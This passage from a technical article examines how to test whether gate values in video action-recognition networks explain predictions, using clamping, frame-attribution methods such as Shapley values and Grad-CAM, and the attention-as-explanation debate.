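Suppose two layers each use a gate to let in history, and each open gate adds 1.5 to the score of the correct class, which needs 1 to win. When both gates are open, clamping either one shut leaves 1.5, so the prediction doesn't change. When both are shut, transplanting an open value into either one changes the prediction. Clamping therefore suggests that neither gate matters, while transplanting suggests that each one decides the outcome. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that the two kinds of test can give conflicting results in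 this way.

If the class needed 2 instead, both gates would have to be open. Closing either would change the prediction, but if both were closed, opening only one would have no effect.

Clamping gates in pairs reveals both arrangements. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes components together to find backups in language models. When it uses random replacement values, it keeps the same random draw across the runs it compares, so the draw can't cause a difference between them. Experiments that shuffle gates likewise need to use the same shuffle in the runs they compare.

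### PERSIST: three gates multiplied together

*PERSIST* (Lin, Stippel and colleagues, 2026) tested three joint gates both by retraining and by clamping. The task was shot-boundary detection, or finding where one continuous camera recording ends and the next begins. Because this isn't action recognition, the study's method is useful here, but its numbers don't carry over to action models.

The difficulty in this task is that a flash, a shaking camera or a sudden caption changes the picture sharply without starting a new shot. Each gate responds to one symptom of such a false alarm:

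- The change gate is high when local evidence for a boundary is strong.
- The transient gate is high when the picture's features jump but the network's running summary of the video doesn't follow.
- The return gate is high when the summary shortly after the event resembles the summary shortly before it.

The network multiplies the three values into a joint gate G and uses it to reduce the boundary evidence:

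reduced evidence = evidence − 0.4 G

final score = base score × (1 − β + β × reduced evidence)

The reduced evidence can't go below 0. The weight β is learned and starts at 0.15. At that value, even a fully open joint gate lowers the multiplier by at most 0.06. The gates also define a training penalty on boundary evidence in background frames that look like false alarms.

The three gates are multiplied together, so a value of 0.9 for one has no effect if another is 0. Lin and colleagues conclude that a gate's effect cannot be isolated from its activation alone. They retrained the network with selected gates held at 1. Multiplying by 1 leaves the product unchanged, whereas multiplying by 0 would have shut off all three gates. They used three random seeds and set the decision thresholds so that every version found the same share of true boundaries. Otherwise, a version could have produced fewer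 false alarms by being less sensitive.

The table gives false alarms averaged over the seeds. For every column except the last, the researchers added artificial disturbances to real shots.

| Active gates | Flash | Fast pan | Text overlay | Archival damage | Scratch | Total | Natural footage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three | 341.3 | 32.3 | 110.0 | 234.7 | 8.0 | 726.3 | 2,207.0 |
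| Change and return | 398.0 | 35.7 | 88.7 | 246.0 | 12.0 | 780.3 | 2,342.0 |
| Change and transient | 371.3 | 32.0 | 105.3 | 262.7 | 8.3 | 779.7 | 2,293.3 |
| Change only | 361.7 | 36.7 | 97.7 | 276.7 | 8.3 | 781.0 | 2,308.0 |
| None | 378.3 | 38.3 | 110.0 | 252.7 | 10.0 | 789.3 | – |

All three partial versions did better than the full model on text overlays, and the version without the transient gate did best. But the full model's count for overlays has a standard deviation of 22 across seeds, about as large as the biggest improvement. Removing the return gate also improved results on fast pans, but only by 0.3.

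On natural footage, every partial version did worse than the full model with the same seed. A removal with no effect would still produce this result one time in eight, and the three comparisons aren't independent because they share the same full-model runs. The effects of the removals aren't additive. Removing the transient gate adds 135 false alarms and removing the return gate adds 86, but removing both adds 101. When one gate is missing, training adapts the rest of the network to the conditions that remain.

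Lin and colleagues also forced the joint gate to 0 in a network that had trained with all three gates. False alarms on the artificial disturbances rose from 723 to 730. A network trained from the same seed without the gates produced 771. With sensitivity matched, training without gates added an average of 63 false alarms over three seeds. The gates therefore helped mostly during training, by making the rest of the network better at avoiding false alarms. Someone who only retrained the network might have concluded that the gates filter out false alarms as the video plays, and someone who only forced the gate to 0 might have concluded that they are nearly useless.

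The gates' activations would also have misled a reader. The joint gate averages 0.171 on true cuts and 0.168 on false alarms with strong local evidence, while the final scores are 0.725 and 0.269. The gate's averages are almost the same for opposite decisions, although Lin and colleagues present the gate values as a way to inspect each decision. The averages are similar partly because the return gate is close to 1 at almost every frame, including inside ordinary shots.

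### Interventions on video recognition models

Two searches of the preprint server arXiv for work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that clamps or transplants gate values in an action recognition network. The searches didn't cover the wider web, so such a study may exist elsewhere.

The closest match was Chereddy's study, which tests attention blocks and MLPs (small networks that process each patch separately) but no gates. It copies one component's output from a clip of a bowling strike into the model's run on a clip of a gutter ball, then measures how much of the final-layer difference between the two clips reappears. Single attention blocks recover 38% to 54% of that difference, and single MLPs recover 42% to 60%. Chereddy concludes that attention gathers evidence and MLPs compose it into an outcome.

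Overlapping ranges and one pair of videos are weak evidence for that, and in layer 10 the attention block recovers more than the MLP. The recovery measure can also overstate recovery, because it compares the lengths of two changes and uses their directions only to set the sign. A change half as long as the original difference and at 80 degrees to it would count as 50% recovery, although it restores only 9% of the difference along the original direction.

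*Concepts in Motion* (2025) includes a control that gate studies could adopt. Its video classifier scores named concepts in each time window before it predicts an action. The paper sets the most influential concepts or windows to zero and compares the result with zeroing the same number at random. For a gate with 2,048 channels, the equivalent test would clamp the 100 channels that change most at action boundaries, then 100 random ones. If both clamps harm the predictions equally, the channels that stand out on a plot are no more important than the rest.

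Tai and colleagues interpret their gate as rising during background frames to preserve information about the past. This could be tested without retraining the model. A researcher would take clips whose last observed frame is background and set the gate on that frame to its average value for action frames. If the model still anticipates the next action just as well, the rise isn't what preserves the useful information.

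## Checking a gate against other measures of frame importance

Clamping a gate shows whether a prediction depends on the gate's value, but not which frames the prediction depends on. Frame attribution methods estimate this by changing the frames or computing gradients, rather than by reading the gate's weights. If a gate gives most of its weight to the frames that these methods rank highest, that is some evidence that its weights reflect frame importance. The strength of this evidence depends on the method, since each has its own errors.

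### Removing or replacing frames

The simplest measure is leave-one-out. A researcher runs the model on the whole clip, runs it again without one frame, and takes the drop in the class score as that frame's importance.

Most video networks expect a fixed number of frames, so a removed frame has to be replaced, for example with a black image, a blurred version of the frame or a copy of its neighbour. The choice of replacement affects the result. In *Temporal Relevance Analysis for Video Action Models*, Fan, Kim and colleagues (2022) cut clips down to a short window of frames and filled the rest with empty images or copies of a real frame. The networks did worse with empty images. Copies look natural individually, but they insert a pause into the movement.

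Leave-one-out also gives two nearly identical frames scores close to 0, even if removing both would change the prediction.

### Grad-CAM

A gradient measures how much the class score would change if a feature changed very slightly. Grad-CAM combines gradients with the features themselves, usually in the last convolutional layer. Mänttäri, Broomé and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Video Features*, compute it for video as follows:

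1. For each channel and time step, average the gradient of the class score over all positions in the picture.
2. Multiply the channel's feature map at that time step by this average.
3. Add up the results over channels, which gives one map per time step.

Averaging each map over positions gives a score per time step. Suppose a time step has two channels with average gradients of 0.5 and −0.2 and average feature values of 2 and 3. Its score is 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.4.

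Grad-CAM needs only one forward and one backward pass, but it has three weaknesses as a frame score. The usual version sets negative values to 0, which hides frames that count against the class. The last layer may also have fewer time steps than the clip has frames. Mänttäri and colleagues tested I3D, a 3D convolutional network whose last layer normally has one time step for every eight frames, and changed two earlier layers to get one for every two frames. Finally, a gradient measures only the effect of tiny changes. If a classifier takes the maximum of two frames' scores, 0.90 and 0.89, the gradient assigns all the importance to the higher-scoring frame, although removing that frame would lower the output by only 0.01.

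### Shapley values over frames

Price and Damen (2020), in *Play Fair*, use Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games. A frame's value is its average effect on the class score when it joins a subset of the other frames:

φ_i = sum over subsets S of w(S) × [f(S with frame i) − f(S)]

w(S) = |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!

Here f is the class score, n is the number of frames, and |S| is the number of frames in S, which never includes frame i. Weighting by w(S) gives the same result as adding the frames one at a time in every possible order and averaging each frame's gain. The order of adding determines only which frames are already present when each one is added. The model always receives the frames in video order.

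Take a clip of three frames with these invented class scores:

| Frames present | Score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 |
| 1, 2 | 0.7 |
| 1, 3 | 0.5 |
| 2, 3 | 0.3 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.6 |

There are six orders in which to add the frames.

| Order of adding | Gain from frame 1 | Gain from frame 2 | Gain from frame 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
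| 1, 3, 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Average | 0.37 | 0.22 | −0.08 |

Before rounding, the averages add up to 0.5, the difference between the scores for the whole clip (0.6) and for no frames (0.1). Leave-one-out gives 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1, which add up to only 0.3, because it ignores the part of the score that frames 1 and 2 can each supply without the other.

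Price and Damen avoid replacement frames by training a separate small network for each number of frames from one to eight. They average the networks' predictions over subsets of every size, and use the class's frequency in the training set as the score for an empty subset. The number of evaluations grows quickly with video length. An exact calculation for a 49-frame video would take about 10^14 evaluations, but they reduce this to 49,000 by sampling subsets. On 16-frame clips, sampling less than 19% of the subsets gave values that correlated at 0.99 with the exact ones.

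### Half the frames lower the score

Price and Damen applied the method to TSN and the Temporal Relational Network (TRN) on the second version of Something-Something. Unlike TSN, TRN combines the features of several frames in order, so it can respond to how the frames differ.

In TRN, an average of four frames out of eight lowered the score of the correct class. Price and Damen call these distracting frames and the others supporting frames. By removing the lowest-valued frames first, they could discard six of the eight without losing accuracy. This doesn't provide a way to improve predictions, since one has to know the correct class to find the distracting frames. But it shows that a frame can have a strong influence and still lower the score of the correct class.

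Frames in the middle of the clip had higher values on average, but the important positions depended on the action. For "plugging something into something", the late frames mattered most, because they rule out the similar class in which the person pulls the plug straight out again.

Measures of frame importance other than the gate can disagree considerably with each other. The correlation between Shapley values and Grad-CAM was 0.89 for TSN but only 0.56 for TRN, probably because TSN has few interactions between frames, so how a method handles them matters less. In one clip of someone closing a cupboard, Shapley values highlighted both the open cupboard and the moment just after it closed, while Grad-CAM highlighted only the open cupboard.

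Discarding the four frames ranked lowest by Shapley values raised TRN's accuracy by 20%. The gain was 8% with Grad-CAM and 7% with integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one. Shapley values have an advantage in this test because they are computed from the model's scores on shortened clips, and the test also uses shortened clips.

### A 3D network and a convolutional LSTM

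Mänttäri and colleagues compared I3D, which applies filters across time, with a convolutional LSTM, whose gates and memory are feature maps. They trained both from scratch on Something-Something, with 16 frames per clip, and searched for the stretch of each clip that mattered most.

Their method learns a mask with a value m between 0 and 1 for every frame. A "freeze" mask removes movement by replacing frames with earlier ones:

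new frame t = (1 − m_t) × frame t + m_t × new frame t−1

This equation has the same form as a mixing gate, with m as the weight on the past, but the researchers applied it to the video frames and trained m to weaken the prediction. They used 300 steps of gradient descent to minimise the class score plus one penalty on the mask's length and another on its gaps. In a separate test, they reversed the order of the masked frames instead of freezing them.

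| | I3D | Convolutional LSTM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 12.5 million | 1.3 million |
| F1 score (precision and recall combined), all classes | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| F1 score on reversed videos | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Average mask length, out of 16 frames | 6.2 | 9.9 |
| Extra drop in class score from freezing, compared with reversing | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Separate Grad-CAM patches per frame | 1.6 | 3.6 |

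The last three rows cover 1,575 clips from eleven classes on which the two networks had fairly similar scores. Mänttäri and colleagues conclude that I3D responds to shorter events. They suggest that the LSTM needs longer masks because its classifier receives hidden states from the whole clip, so hiding a short event still leaves plenty of evidence.

The mask lengths are only a rough guide. For the LSTM, the mask was often too short to lower the score. In a clip of someone clapping, from a different dataset, freezing the masked frames changed the LSTM's score from 0.996 to 0.997, so those frames were hardly critical. I3D also scored higher in each of the eleven classes and has more than nine times as many parameters, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of gates.

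The study analyzes both networks without examining their internal states, so it doesn't plot the LSTM's gates. Plotting them would be a useful check. If the forget gates stay near 1, early frames keep their weight until the end of the clip, which would fit the longer masks. If the gates often close, something else must explain the longer masks.

### Relevance between pairs of frames

A single score per frame is a poor match for gates that exchange features between neighbouring frames. Fan and colleagues study networks that make a prediction at each frame and average the results. They measure how much the prediction at one frame depends on every other frame, instead of giving each frame a single score.

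Fan and colleagues' measure builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score backwards through the network and divides each unit's share, called its relevance, among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to a unit with a relevance of 1, they get 0.75 and 0.25. Fan and colleagues keep only positive weights in most layers and subtract the relevance that isn't specific to the class. This gives a table whose entry a_ij is the relevance of frame j to the prediction at frame i. They define the temporal range of frame i as the shortest run of frames around it that contains 97.5% of the relevance in its row.

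With 16 input frames, an I3D network had an average range of 6.6 frames on Kinetics and 8.2 on Something-Something. Increasing the input from 8 to 32 frames added only about two frames to the range. To check these ranges, Fan and colleagues limited each prediction to a window of frames. Accuracy stopped improving once the window reached about 8 frames on Kinetics and 10 on Something-Something, which fits the measured ranges.

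A longer range did not make a network more accurate, so a gate that lets in more context is not evidence of a better model. Across 15 models, the correlation between range and accuracy was −0.004 on a reduced version of Kinetics and −0.023 on a reduced Something-Something. In one 16-frame network, widening the temporal filters from 3 to 7 frames raised the range from 8.0 to 13.4, while accuracy fell from 68.6% to 68.1%.

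Human judgement was also a poor guide to a class's range in I3D. Of the 18 Something-Something classes in which people had found temporal information most important, only four were among the 18 with the longest range. A gate curve that matches a person's idea of when context should matter may likewise be a poor guide to how the model uses context.

For a mixing gate, the natural comparison is between the current frame's share of the output and a_ii divided by the sum of row i, which is the share of relevance that stays with frame i. To extend the method to a gated network, the researcher must also choose how to divide relevance between the gate and the signal, because the network computes both and multiplies them.

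### Computing the agreement

The comparison requires converting the gate values into frame shares, using the product of later gates and the size of each frame's contribution. The example uses the four-frame recurrence from earlier, now with inputs of equal size and invented Shapley values.

| Frame | Gate | Weight at the end | Shapley value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.016 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.729 | −0.40 |
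| 3 | 0.1 | 0.090 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.30 |

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It is the number of frame pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means no overall agreement.

The final weights rank the frames 2, 4, 3, 1, and the Shapley values rank them 4, 3, 1, 2. Three pairs agree and three disagree, so tau is 0. If we ignore the signs of the Shapley values, their ranking becomes 2, 4, 3, 1 and tau is 1. The weights measure how much of a frame entered the state, regardless of whether it helped the class, so it is fairer to compare them with the absolute Shapley values. If the classifier is linear, a researcher can compare signed values instead by multiplying each frame's contribution to the state by the classifier's weights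 for that class.

A single short clip is weak evidence, because four frames have only 24 possible rankings and a random one gives a tau of 1 about 4% of the time. The average tau over many clips is more informative, with error bars computed by resampling whole videos. Context gating and the gated S3D network don't rank frames, so this test can't be applied to them.

### An untrained model as a control

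Agreement can come from the architecture alone. Suppose a recurrent model has random parameters and all its gates are close to 0.5. The final weights of four frames, from first to last, are then about 0.06, 0.13, 0.25 and 0.5. Removing a late frame changes the output more than removing an early one because the late frame makes up more of the state, so tau could be close to 1 before the model has learned anything.

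When an untrained model's gate agrees with other measures of frame importance, its weights still correctly describe what the model computes, but the agreement doesn't support the claim that the gate learned to pick out informative frames. Researchers should therefore repeat the whole comparison with randomly initialised copies of the model and report both results.

If both values are high, position may be hiding the differences between clips. To isolate those differences, the researcher can subtract each position's average over all clips from the gate shares, do the same for the outside scores, and rank the frames again.

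### Shuffled frames and models that ignore order

A second control feeds the frames to the trained model in random order and recomputes both measures. The gate responds to what a frame shows if the frame keeps its gate value wherever it lands, and to time in the clip if the values stay with the positions. The class scores should also be recorded, because they show whether frame order affects the prediction.

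Gates can vary across frames even in a model that ignores frame order. Suppose a network computes each gate from its own frame and adds up the gated features. Three frames have feature values of 5, 1 and 3 and gates of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5, so the output is 4.5 + 0.2 + 1.5 = 6.2. Shuffling the frames shuffles their gates in the same way, so the sum is still 6.2. The gate might still agree perfectly with Shapley values, because it selects informative frames without using their order.

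Claiming that a gate tracks how an action unfolds requires showing both that it agrees with frame scores and, separately, that it is sensitive to frame order.

### Is attention an explanation?

Researchers in language processing have argued since 2019 over whether attention weights explain a prediction, and much of the argument applies to gates.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argue that for attention to be a faithful explanation, it should agree with other measures of importance, and different attention weights should lead to different predictions. They mainly tested recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and then apply attention to the hidden states.

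Attention weights agreed only modestly with gradients. Kendall's tau between them averaged 0.37 on film reviews. On posts about hockey or baseball, it averaged 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent encoder with one that processes each word separately, tau rose to about 0.65 on both datasets. They suspect that the recurrent encoder causes the low agreement, because each hidden state can contain information from every word, while a plot of the attention weights shows each state's weight on a single word.

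Next, for each text, they searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the model's output by no more than 0.01. For many texts, they found weights that were almost as far from the originals as possible. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", yet the model's output was the same. Records of patients diagnosed with diabetes were an exception, probably because a few words are enough to identify the diagnosis.

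Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that these alternative weights don't belong to any model. The network computes its attention with parameters that it learned together with everything else, whereas Jain and Wallace set the weights by hand, separately for each text. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that the existence of another explanation doesn't make the first one false. They proposed four tests:

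- **Equal weights.** Train the model with attention fixed at equal weights. On two news datasets, the F1 score fell by less than 0.01, so attention there has little to explain.
- **Random seeds.** Train the model several times and measure how much attention varies anyway.
- **Weights as guides.** Take the attention weights from the trained model and use them in a simple classifier that processes each word on its own.
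- **A trained adversary.** Train one complete model to match the original's predictions on all texts while keeping its attention as different as possible.

The adversary succeeded, though its attention was less extreme than the weights found separately for each text. When used as guides, its weights performed poorly, as these F1 scores show.

| Weights in the simple classifier | Diabetes records | Film reviews |
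| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| From the original model's attention | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary's attention | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The original attention weights therefore contained some information about which words matter that the adversary's weights lacked. On an anaemia dataset, however, the adversary's weights worked just as well.

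Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention explains a model's output depends on the kind of explanation one wants. A plausible explanation makes sense to a person, and a faithful one matches how the model reached its output. They accept that their adversarial models are a reason to hesitate before treating attention as the one faithful explanation.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested only whether attention correctly ranks the inputs to its own layer by importance. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. Erasing the highest weight usually had more effect than erasing a random one, but it rarely changed the class. They then erased inputs in order, from the highest ranked down, until the class changed. In 10 of their 16 models with encoders, ranking by gradient needed fewer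 erasures than ranking by attention for more than half of the texts. They call attention a noisy predictor of importance.

### Which arguments apply to gates

The objection about mixed hidden states applies fully here too, because a GRU's candidate state can already contain information from earlier frames. Gate weights should agree better with other measures of frame importance in networks where each gated signal comes from a single frame.

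Non-uniqueness is an even bigger problem for raw gate values than for attention. As shown earlier, rescaling the two branches of a mixing gate can shift its values without changing any prediction or history's share of the output. An adversarial test for gates should therefore maximize differences in that share rather than in the raw values.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's tests need only small changes to work on gates. For the equal-weights test, a researcher can train a network with one constant per gate channel. For the guide test, a researcher can use the frame shares as fixed weights in a classifier that processes each frame separately, then compare its accuracy with what it achieves using equal weights. A gate that reacts to the order of events might fail the guide test and still be faithful, because the classifier can't use order.

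Other arguments depend on the attention weights adding up to 1. Jain and Wallace, for example, reason that the words "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the output. Independent gates can all be open at once, so two frames with high gates are not competing explanations.

Serrano and Smith's erasure test doesn't transfer directly to gates either. They rescaled the remaining weights so that the output wouldn't shrink to a size that never occurred in training. The table shows the result of applying their procedure to the four-frame example as if its weights were attention weights, then the result of closing the gate at frame 2 instead.

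| | Original weight | Frame 2 erased, the rest rescaled | Gate closed at frame 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial state | 0.065 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| Frame 1 | 0.016 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Frame 2 | 0.729 | 0 | 0 |
| Frame 3 | 0.090 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Frame 4 | 0.100 | 0.37 | 0.10 |

Rescaling raises every remaining weight by the same factor. Closing the gate raises only the weights of frame 1 and the initial state, and most of the freed weight goes to the initial state. If that state is zero, the four frames keep a total weight of only 0.35, so the output may well shrink. A change in the prediction could then come from the missing frame, the larger weight of frame 1, or the smaller output.

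### Where the dispute stands in 2026

The two sides have moved closer but have not settled the debate. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review it and conclude that attention gives a partial signal, useful for forming hypotheses that an intervention then has to test. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still calls the question contested. It notes that most earlier evidence comes from text classifiers, and it extends the question to language models that generate text. It does this by shifting 16% to 24% of the attention and checking whether behaviour changes in the predicted direction.

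*In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) reports that attention weights remain a common debugging tool, although attention in deep layers becomes diffuse and hard to trace back to particular inputs. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) builds attention weights into established explanation methods.

Kadem and Zheng also describe three criteria for faithfulness, which they trace to Jacovi and Goldberg. Removing what an explanation marks as important should hurt performance, removing what it marks as unimportant should not, and models that compute the same function should get the same explanation. Raw gate values fail the last criterion because of the rescaling, but history shares pass it in that case.

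*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) raises a more basic objection to using attention to find the inputs that mattered most, which is that other methods exist for exactly that purpose. The same objection seems right for using gates to rank frames. A gate is more useful for showing what frame scores can't, such as how much of an output came through the memory and how much came directly from the current frame.

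### When the measures disagree

A mismatch alone doesn't refute a gate reading, because gradients and leave-one-out scores are not ground truth, as Jain and Wallace warn. The benchmark is therefore how well the outside measures agree with each other. In Jain and Wallace's experiments, gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other better than either did with attention, by more than 0.2 on average, and this comparison is stronger evidence than the low correlations alone. In Price and Damen's TRN, Shapley values and Grad-CAM correlated at 0.56, so a gate that reached 0.5 with either of them, on the same statistic, would be doing about as well as could be expected.

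The measures also answer different questions, and the form of the mismatch often points to the reason.

| Mismatch | Possible reason | Next test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large gate share, little effect when the frame is removed | Another frame shows the same thing | Remove both frames |
| Small gate share, large effect when the frame is removed | The frame changes other frames' gates or reaches the output around the gate | Remove the frame with all gates held at their recorded values |
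| Large gate share, negative Shapley value | The frame supports a rival class | Compute Shapley values for the rival class |
| Large effect when the frame is removed, gradient near 0 | The output barely responds to small changes | Reduce the frame's features in steps |
| Different results with black and copied frames | The replacement itself affects the model | Use a model that accepts fewer frames |

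Holding the gates at their recorded values while removing a frame separates the effect of losing the frame's content from the effect of the gates changing in response. Suppose removing a frame lowers the class score by 0.30 when the gates can react and by 0.10 when they can't. The frame's own content then accounts for about 0.10 of the drop, and the change in the gates accounts for the other 0.20. A gate share measures only the content, so it should be compared with the 0.10. Jain and Wallace likewise held attention weights fixed when they computed their gradients.

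If the mismatch remains after these tests and the outside measures agree with each other, the gate reading is probably wrong about which frames mattered. It may still be right about the balance between memory and the current frame, which a ranking of frames doesn't measure.
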